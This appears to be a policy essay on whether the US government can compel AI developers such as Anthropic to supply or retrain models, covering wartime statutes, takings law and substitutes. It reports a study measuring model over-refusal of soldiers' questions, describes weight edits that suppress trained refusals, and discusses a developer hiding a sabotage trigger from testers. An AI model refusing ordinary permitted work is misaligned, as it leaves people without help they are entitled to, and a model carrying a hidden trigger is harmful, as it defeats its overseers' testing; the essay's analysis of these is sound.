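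The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had warned in February that using the Act as a weapon against American companies would shatter its bipartisan support, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported. The vote suggests that bipartisan support survived, though for a narrower law. In June, House members also filed amendments to the annual defence bill that would add the limits in the committee's bill or simply extend the Act to 2031. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

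The administration has mostly used the Act to spend money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes grants in October for a gas pipeline and for power lines, neither of which required the government to compel anyone.

### Section 606 and the meaning of "communication"

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest modern law to the 1918 resolution. Once the president proclaims a war or the threat of one, he may close any facility for wire communication or put it under the control of a government department, with just compensation for the owner. He can do the same to radio stations after proclaiming only a national emergency. If an owner disputes the government's valuation, the government pays 75 per cent of that amount and the owner can sue for more.

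Starlink's ground stations in the United States are plainly radio stations, so this power reaches SpaceX. Whether it reaches Anthropic depends on the Act's definition of wire communication, which covers sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable, together with the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". A government lawyer could argue that a user's request and the model's reply are both messages, and that the data centre is therefore part of the system that carries them. But the data centre mainly generates the reply, and transmitting it is a minor part of what it does. If answering questions over a network made a computer a communication facility, most of the computers in the country would qualify. A judge who expects vast powers to be granted in clear words would probably reject that reading, though no court has ruled on it.

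If the government won the argument, it would get the buildings, the machines and perhaps the models stored on them, and could keep those models running. But nothing in Section 606 would oblige engineers to train another one.

### Steel mills and the power that Congress let go

A president might also claim that his power as commander-in-chief lets him seize a model without any statute. Harry Truman claimed such power over steel mills on 8 April 1952, when a strike was about to close the industry during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's mills, and Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

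Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president can take private property only if Congress or the Constitution authorizes it, and that neither had. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized his actions, weakest when he defies what Congress has decided, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

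In 1952, two statutes allowed the government to take property for defence, and Truman had followed neither. One was Title II of the Defense Production Act, which Congress let expire the next year along with the Act's powers over prices and labour disputes. A president who simply seized Anthropic's weights would therefore be claiming a power that Congress once granted and then let expire, which is close to the situation in which Jackson thought presidential power was weakest.

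The other statute, a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses to fill the order. The section was written for factories. Claude Gov fits its terms better than the commercial version of Claude does, but Claude Gov was also offered to civilian agencies, so it was hardly an exclusively military product.

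### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market value of what the owner lost, when it takes private property for public use. It does not forbid a taking that Congress has authorized, so it mainly affects how much the government must pay.

The owner's loss is hard to value when the government takes a copy of a model, because the owner keeps the original. If the Pentagon ran the copy only on its own systems, Anthropic could keep selling Claude to everyone else, and its loss might be little more than a licence fee. If the Pentagon gave the file to a rival, the loss could be enormous, because a trade secret is worth little once competitors have it. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

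A government that temporarily took over a whole AI company might have to pay for the customers the company lost. In the Second World War, the US Army ran a commercial laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the owner's customers went elsewhere. The Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim compensation for the value of that lost business as well as for the use of the building. An AI developer's customers can change supplier in an afternoon, so compensation for a temporary seizure could approach the price of buying the company.

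If the Pentagon already has copies of a model on its systems, breaking the contract would be easier than using any of these powers. Courts usually make the federal government pay damages for a breach rather than ordering it to stop.

### Which power reaches which demand

| Demand | Most plausible power | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Existing weights | Allocation under Title I | Anthropic sells the use of its models, not the file, and the requisition power expired in 1953 |
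| Continued service | A priority order to the developer, its cloud provider or both | The Act may lapse |
| Removal of a contract ban | Allocation, with conditions | Dispute over whether this is a new product |
| Removal of a trained refusal | Allocation, or retraining by another contractor if the government lawfully holds the weights | No clear authority to demand a changed model |
| New training by the firm's staff | Title I, on its broadest reading | No clear authority, possible free speech claim, and staff may resign |

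One demand tends to lead to another. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of such a lab, describes a hypothetical government that wins access to an existing model and finds within three months that the model is no longer among the best. The government then obtains the newest version, which refuses some military requests because of its training. Finally, it compels the lab to train the refusals out. The lab takes twice as long as usual to do this, and several senior researchers leave.

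The story is invented, and it assumes that the staff side with their employer, though some might be glad to do the work. But its legal point is sound, because an order under the Act binds the company and leaves its engineers free to quit. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, also bans forced labour. Wilson's government did not face the problem of staff quitting in 1918, because the managers it needed were content to stay.

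### Agreements in place of orders

The US government used to require developers to provide information about frontier models, but now it asks for it. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which covers information-gathering, to make developers report on training runs and safety tests. President Trump rescinded that order. His own executive order of June 2026 rejects licensing and instead invites developers to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, according to The Cairo Review. Participation is voluntary, though several AI executives reportedly think the government expects it.

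The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

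These deadlines concern how a company supervises its own technology, not which military uses a supplier must allow, so the accord does not resolve Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The White House was dealing with Anthropic as a partner in AI safety only days after the D.C. Circuit had upheld the company's exclusion as a supply chain risk. An outside auditor might still help a little, because the Pentagon might find Anthropic's doubts about reliability easier to accept or rebut if someone other than the seller had tested the models.

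### Contract rules and the defence bill

The Pentagon's own contract rule is still the most direct pressure on suppliers. Hegseth's January memorandum set a 180-day deadline for adding "any lawful use" language to AI contracts, and that deadline passed in early July.

Congress has so far focused more on how the military should use AI than on what suppliers may forbid. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft of the 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. Weapons with autonomous functions would need human supervision, a way to stop them and records of how they chose their targets. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Its limits on domestic surveillance are vaguer than those in rival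 Democratic bills.

If this draft became law, the Pentagon could no longer rewrite its autonomous weapons rules on its own. The draft would do less to address Amodei's worry about surveillance.

Other parts of the defence bills could affect suppliers more. Both chambers want the Pentagon to receive "government purpose rights" by default, which generally let it use a contractor's technical data and software for government work and share them with other contractors. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the House version would apply this to all software under a contract unless the supplier proves otherwise, while the Senate's covers only noncommercial products. If model weights counted as software, the House wording might let the Pentagon hire another company to retrain the model to remove a refusal. Anthropic would no doubt argue that it developed Claude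 with private money as a commercial product. The bills were also drafted more with repair manuals and spare parts in mind than AI.

A House committee has already voted down an amendment responding to the Anthropic dispute. One member objected that "We haven't even figured out what to do on artificial intelligence as a body", according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. Legis1, which covers Congress, reported that members of both parties on the Senate committee were planning to take up suppliers' contract terms in the defence bill. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its bill but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails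 on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to add stronger limits.

### China's powers over its developers

Chinese law gives the state broader powers and leaves companies less room to contest them. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer publishing two bans on military use and suing the defence ministry. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and the National Defence Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the government requisition civilian resources, with compensation. Officials rarely need to invoke these laws. The Cairo Review lists milder tools, such as model registration, data rules, control over computing power, state purchasing and Communist Party channels inside companies.

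But these powers have the same limit as the American ones. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than it can compel good research, because its best labs also depend on scarce engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas American ones supply the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

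## How far does a frontier model resemble a cable, a transmitter or a satellite?

Lawyers who apply the laws of 1934 and 1950 to an AI developer have to argue about whether a model is more like a telegraph line or a steel mill. Military planners need the comparison because it suggests how soon a refusal would hurt them and which of the older remedies might help. AI differs from the earlier technologies in six ways, some of which strengthen the developer's position while others weaken it.

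| Property | Submarine cable | Radio station | Satellite network | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to field a substitute | Years for a new line | Years, for the US Navy after 1899 | Years | An afternoon for an ordinary customer; about seven months for the Pentagon in 2026 |
| Copying | Needs a second cable | Needs the design and the patent rights | Needs another fleet of satellites | Takes hours |
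| New versions | Repairs only | Spare parts, and better sets every few years | Replacement satellites | Several a year |
| Where limits sit | Landing licences, staff at the stations | Operators' standing orders | The operator's software settings | The contract, the service or the model's trained behaviour |
| Staff | Operators and repair crews, daily | Operators, daily | Control engineers, daily | Few to run a copy, many to train the next model |
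| Part in decisions | Carries them | Carries them | Carries them, including signals that steer weapons | Helps to make them |

### How far behind the substitutes are

Anyone can download some AI models and run them on their own machines, where no company can switch them off. If every leading developer refused to serve a state, it could still use the best of these models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days downloadable models trail closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers or license to chosen customers. For each downloadable model, it finds the day a closed model first reached the same score on a common index of benchmarks, or standard tests. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177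 days behind. The true gaps may be longer, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Other measures give similar lags for general ability and longer ones for some military work. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. For cybersecurity, Barry's October analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading downloadable model matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested an earlier version of that model and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten.

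Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models can substitute for frontier models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, but a military customer's questions are private.

Even ten months is short compared with the wait for a new satellite network. This difference matters most to client states. Ukraine cannot download a replacement for Starlink, but a government with enough computers could download Kimi or Ergo today, and neither Washington nor Beijing could take back the copy. The Pentagon is very unlikely to put a Chinese model on a classified network, so six months is a better estimate of its position than three.

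### Seven months to replace Claude

If only test scores mattered, the Pentagon could have replaced Claude almost immediately. According to jhallard, the former lab engineer, the leading closed developers overtake one another on public rankings within weeks. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals were calling small AI suppliers by early April.

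Putting another model to work took much longer. In June, three months after the removal order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal until 31 August, a long-anticipated step (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Officials had fast-tracked the move of all classified work off Claude, but in September it was still unfinished, and they expected to complete it by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

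According to Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, the Pentagon had completed its move away from Anthropic's models by mid-October. He said on American television that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir's Maven platform had used Claude, so Sankar was well placed to know, but he also had a commercial reason to call the change painless.

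Most of the delay probably came from work that benchmarks do not measure. A supplier needs a security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months, and its cloud service needs separate approval for each level of secrecy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, every new model must also pass tests in which the Pentagon and its cloud providers give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Contractors also have to check that software they built around Claude still works with a model that may answer the same prompt differently.

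An emergency replacement may take less than seven months. Claude kept working throughout that period, and the original order allowed six months, so nobody had to replace it quickly.

### What a copy is worth

In 1898 American sailors came under fire while cutting a few cables. By contrast, an enemy would achieve little by destroying one copy of a model if the government had stored others elsewhere.

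Taking a copy of a model is more like licensing a patent than like Burleson's seizure of Mackay's cables, because the developer keeps the original. The British Post Office's 1909 purchase covered Marconi's future patents as well as his existing ones, whereas a government that holds a copy of a model has something like the rights to the existing patents only.

The copy still needs a data centre full of specialized chips. If a commercial cloud company owns the data centre, that company may have the veto the developer has given up. A state that wants independence from both has to own the machines as well.

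### Why the next version matters more than the next repair

AI models go out of date more quickly than telegraph cables did. A cable laid in the 1870s needed repairs but remained useful after someone laid a better one elsewhere. In Raschka's figures, three successive versions of Claude Fable took or extended the lead between June and December 2026.

To improve an installed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces it entirely, whereas a software company would send a small update. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The majority opinion later relied on the same point.

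The need for new versions depends on the task, though. Jhallard observes that armed forces often prefer a well-tested system to the newest one, but that small advantages matter a lot in cyberwarfare. A model that translates captured documents well will do so just as well next year, but one that defends a network may fail if the attacker has a newer model.

### Limits that travel with the model

A state can override a limit in a contract by breaking the contract and paying damages. To override a limit built into the service, such as SpaceX's speed cap, it would need control of the provider's computers, though the provider can remove the limit in minutes. A limit trained into a model is present in every copy, and nobody can remove it by changing a setting. The closest historical parallel is Marconi's wireless operators, who had standing orders to refuse rivals' messages, but a navy could replace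 them.

Researchers have begun to measure how often trained limits get in the way of military work. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and a model might well refuse. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another AI model then judged whether each flagged reply was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance. The team counted blank replies separately because these probably came from filters outside the model.

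| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

These rates are a poor estimate of how often a model would refuse a soldier in ordinary use, because the veterans chose questions likely to provoke a refusal. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if the public ones look unsuitable. But the models can still be compared with each other, since they were all given the same questions. Anthropic's public models answered far more of them than OpenAI's, although OpenAI was the company that signed with the Pentagon. A developer's contract terms are evidently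 a poor guide to what its model will do. The Pentagon has since received versions tuned for military use, which may refuse much less.

Tuning does not always reduce refusals. A model that EdgeRunner had adapted from a downloadable OpenAI model refused 96.7% of the questions, almost exactly as many as the original. The company then altered the model's weights to suppress refusals, which cut the rate to 29.0% and lowered scores on other military tasks by about 2% on average. A state that holds the weights and employs people who can change them may therefore be able to remove much, but perhaps not all, of a trained limit without the developer's help.

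*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of test. It gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and no model refused more than about 2% of them. The questions tested knowledge of the rules, and reviewers had removed violent content so that alarming words would not trigger a refusal.

Two smaller models still refused questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage" and "hostile intent". DeepSeek R1, the public model most willing to answer the veterans' questions, refused questions in nine of this test's twelve subject areas. Johns and colleagues counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some of these refusals may have been badly formatted answers. Even so, a buyer could not have predicted R1's results on one test from its results on the other. The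 Pentagon therefore has to test the exact model version it will use, on the exact tasks it will assign.

### People who can leave

Wilson's government needed thousands of operators to run the telegraph each day, and a strike in 1919 could interrupt service within hours. An installed model needs only a small technical team. The developer's staff cannot stop it by walking out, though the state depends on them much more when it wants a better model.

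Jhallard argues that a leading lab depends heavily on a few people. An outstanding researcher may earn fifty times as much as a good one, and California law lets either move to a competitor. Many of the most valuable researchers are already rich and care more about the purpose of their work than about more pay. As of early 2026, Meta had hired away top researchers with packages worth tens of millions of dollars but still had not caught up with the leaders. If jhallard is right, a government that seized a lab could lose the researchers who make it competitive.

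But this protection for developers may not last. Every leading lab is trying to automate its research, and jhallard thinks a company run by fifteen executives and a lot of software would be much easier to coerce than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. The government is used to dealing with executives. Nobody knows how soon such a lab might exist, or whether the last few dozen researchers would be the hardest to replace.

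### Carrying an order and helping to choose it

A telegraph company that carried an order to attack had no part in choosing the target. Military users have employed Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, as Amodei wrote in February, and such work shapes what commanders decide. American officers told Fox News that humans made the final decisions in the war with Iran. In principle, a model could make such decisions itself. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes how Claude could identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack and launch a weapon.

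Amodei's argument that a maker knows its product's faults is stronger when the product gives advice. Officers who would notice a dead telegraph line at once might not notice a wrong answer stated confidently. In the ARMOR test, the best models got about one in twenty questions wrong, on subjects such as civilian casualties and the treatment of prisoners.

The state's objections become stronger too. Anthropic trains Claude to balance helpfulness against harm and to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Those values could influence which options the model recommends to a general, even if it never refuses a request. Commanders reasonably want to know whose judgement they are relying on, a concern that never arose with radio stations.

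### An installed model whose developer refuses the next one

Suppose a government has a copy of the best available model on its own servers, with a lasting right to use it, and the developer refuses to supply the next version. One measure of the loss is task length, meaning the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully in half of its attempts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts one leading closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and estimates that task length for closed models has been doubling every 5.5 months.

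The table below starts with a 12-hour model and assumes that every newer model improves at that rate. It uses Raschka's rounded gaps of three and six months for the downloadable models.

| Task length, in hours | Day of the refusal | Six months later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's installed copy | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Best closed model | 12 | 26 | 250 |
| Best downloadable model | 8 | 18 | 170 |
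| Best American downloadable model | 6 | 12 | 120 |

On the first day the government loses almost nothing, because its copy works as well as it did the day before. But it no longer has the developer's engineers or any help with faults found later. In March, Anthropic promised that its engineers would continue to provide such support during the Pentagon's transition.

After six months, customers of the best closed model can give it tasks about twice as long as before. By then, the government's copy is only as good as an American model that anyone can download. If another company will sell to the government, and the replacement takes as long as Claude's did, the government can have a better model in about a month. In the loss formula for substitutes, the installed copy is therefore an excellent stopgap at first but becomes steadily worse.

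After two years the copy is far behind, but by then the government should have stopped using it for demanding work. Even if every leading developer refused to sell, the government could switch to a better downloadable model whenever one appeared. That model could do tasks about half to two-thirds as long as the best closed model could, a much smaller gap than the one between 12 hours and 250. Even the smaller gap could be serious for a cyber unit whose opponent had the best model.

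The two-year figures are rough. Mozilla finds that downloadable models have been improving faster than closed ones, doubling every 3.9 months, and would take the lead in less than a year if both trends continued. Developers could also stop publishing their models, which would leave the government with only the models it had already downloaded.

The US Navy was in a similar position in 1904, when it owned its German radio sets but depended on Germany for spare parts. The government in the example can change suppliers more easily than the Navy could, because its copy of the model does not wear out and good rival models already exist. If the model ran on the developer's servers instead, the government could lose the service overnight, as Ukraine could with Starlink.

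### Where the comparison misleads

Anyone who reasons from cables and satellites may exaggerate a developer's power. Dewey needed one particular cable in Manila, and Ukraine's drones needed one particular satellite network. But in 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to replace Anthropic, and the Pentagon completed the switch in about seven months, apparently without a failed operation. On this view, Anthropic could only ever inconvenience its customer, and the history of firms with no close competitor is largely irrelevant.

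That argument is convincing about contracts but less so about trained behaviour, because rival models may all refuse the same request. Every OpenAI and Amazon model that FitzGerald and colleagues tested refused at least 87% of the veterans' questions. The developers had probably all trained their models to avoid helping with violence, and a soldier's questions sound violent. The refusals did not result from an agreement between the developers to obstruct the army.

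The comparison could also understate a developer's power, because a trained disposition is hard to inspect. An engineer can calculate where a cable is broken by sending a current down it, but nobody can list the requests a model will refuse by reading its billions of numbers. The Pentagon can only test examples. Suppose a model would wrongly refuse one request in 10,000. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen requests would have a 90% chance of missing the fault, and the Pentagon would need about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model refuses only in circumstances that arise in a real war, ordinary test requests may never reveal the fault.

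This is a good reason to distrust a model in an emergency, but it gives the developer less control than it seems to. Musk could look at a map of the front and decide where Starlink should work that night. A trained refusal is hard to aim at one operation, as is a limit announced in advance, and the developer cannot lift it for a higher price until a new model is ready. A developer that wanted to sabotage one operation would have to guess its details in advance and hide the trigger from everyone who tested the model. An accidental refusal is much more likely, and it could come from any supplier's model, even if the supplier had agreed to all lawful uses. A state would therefore want a second company's model, and also a human team that can do the most urgent work if both models refuse.
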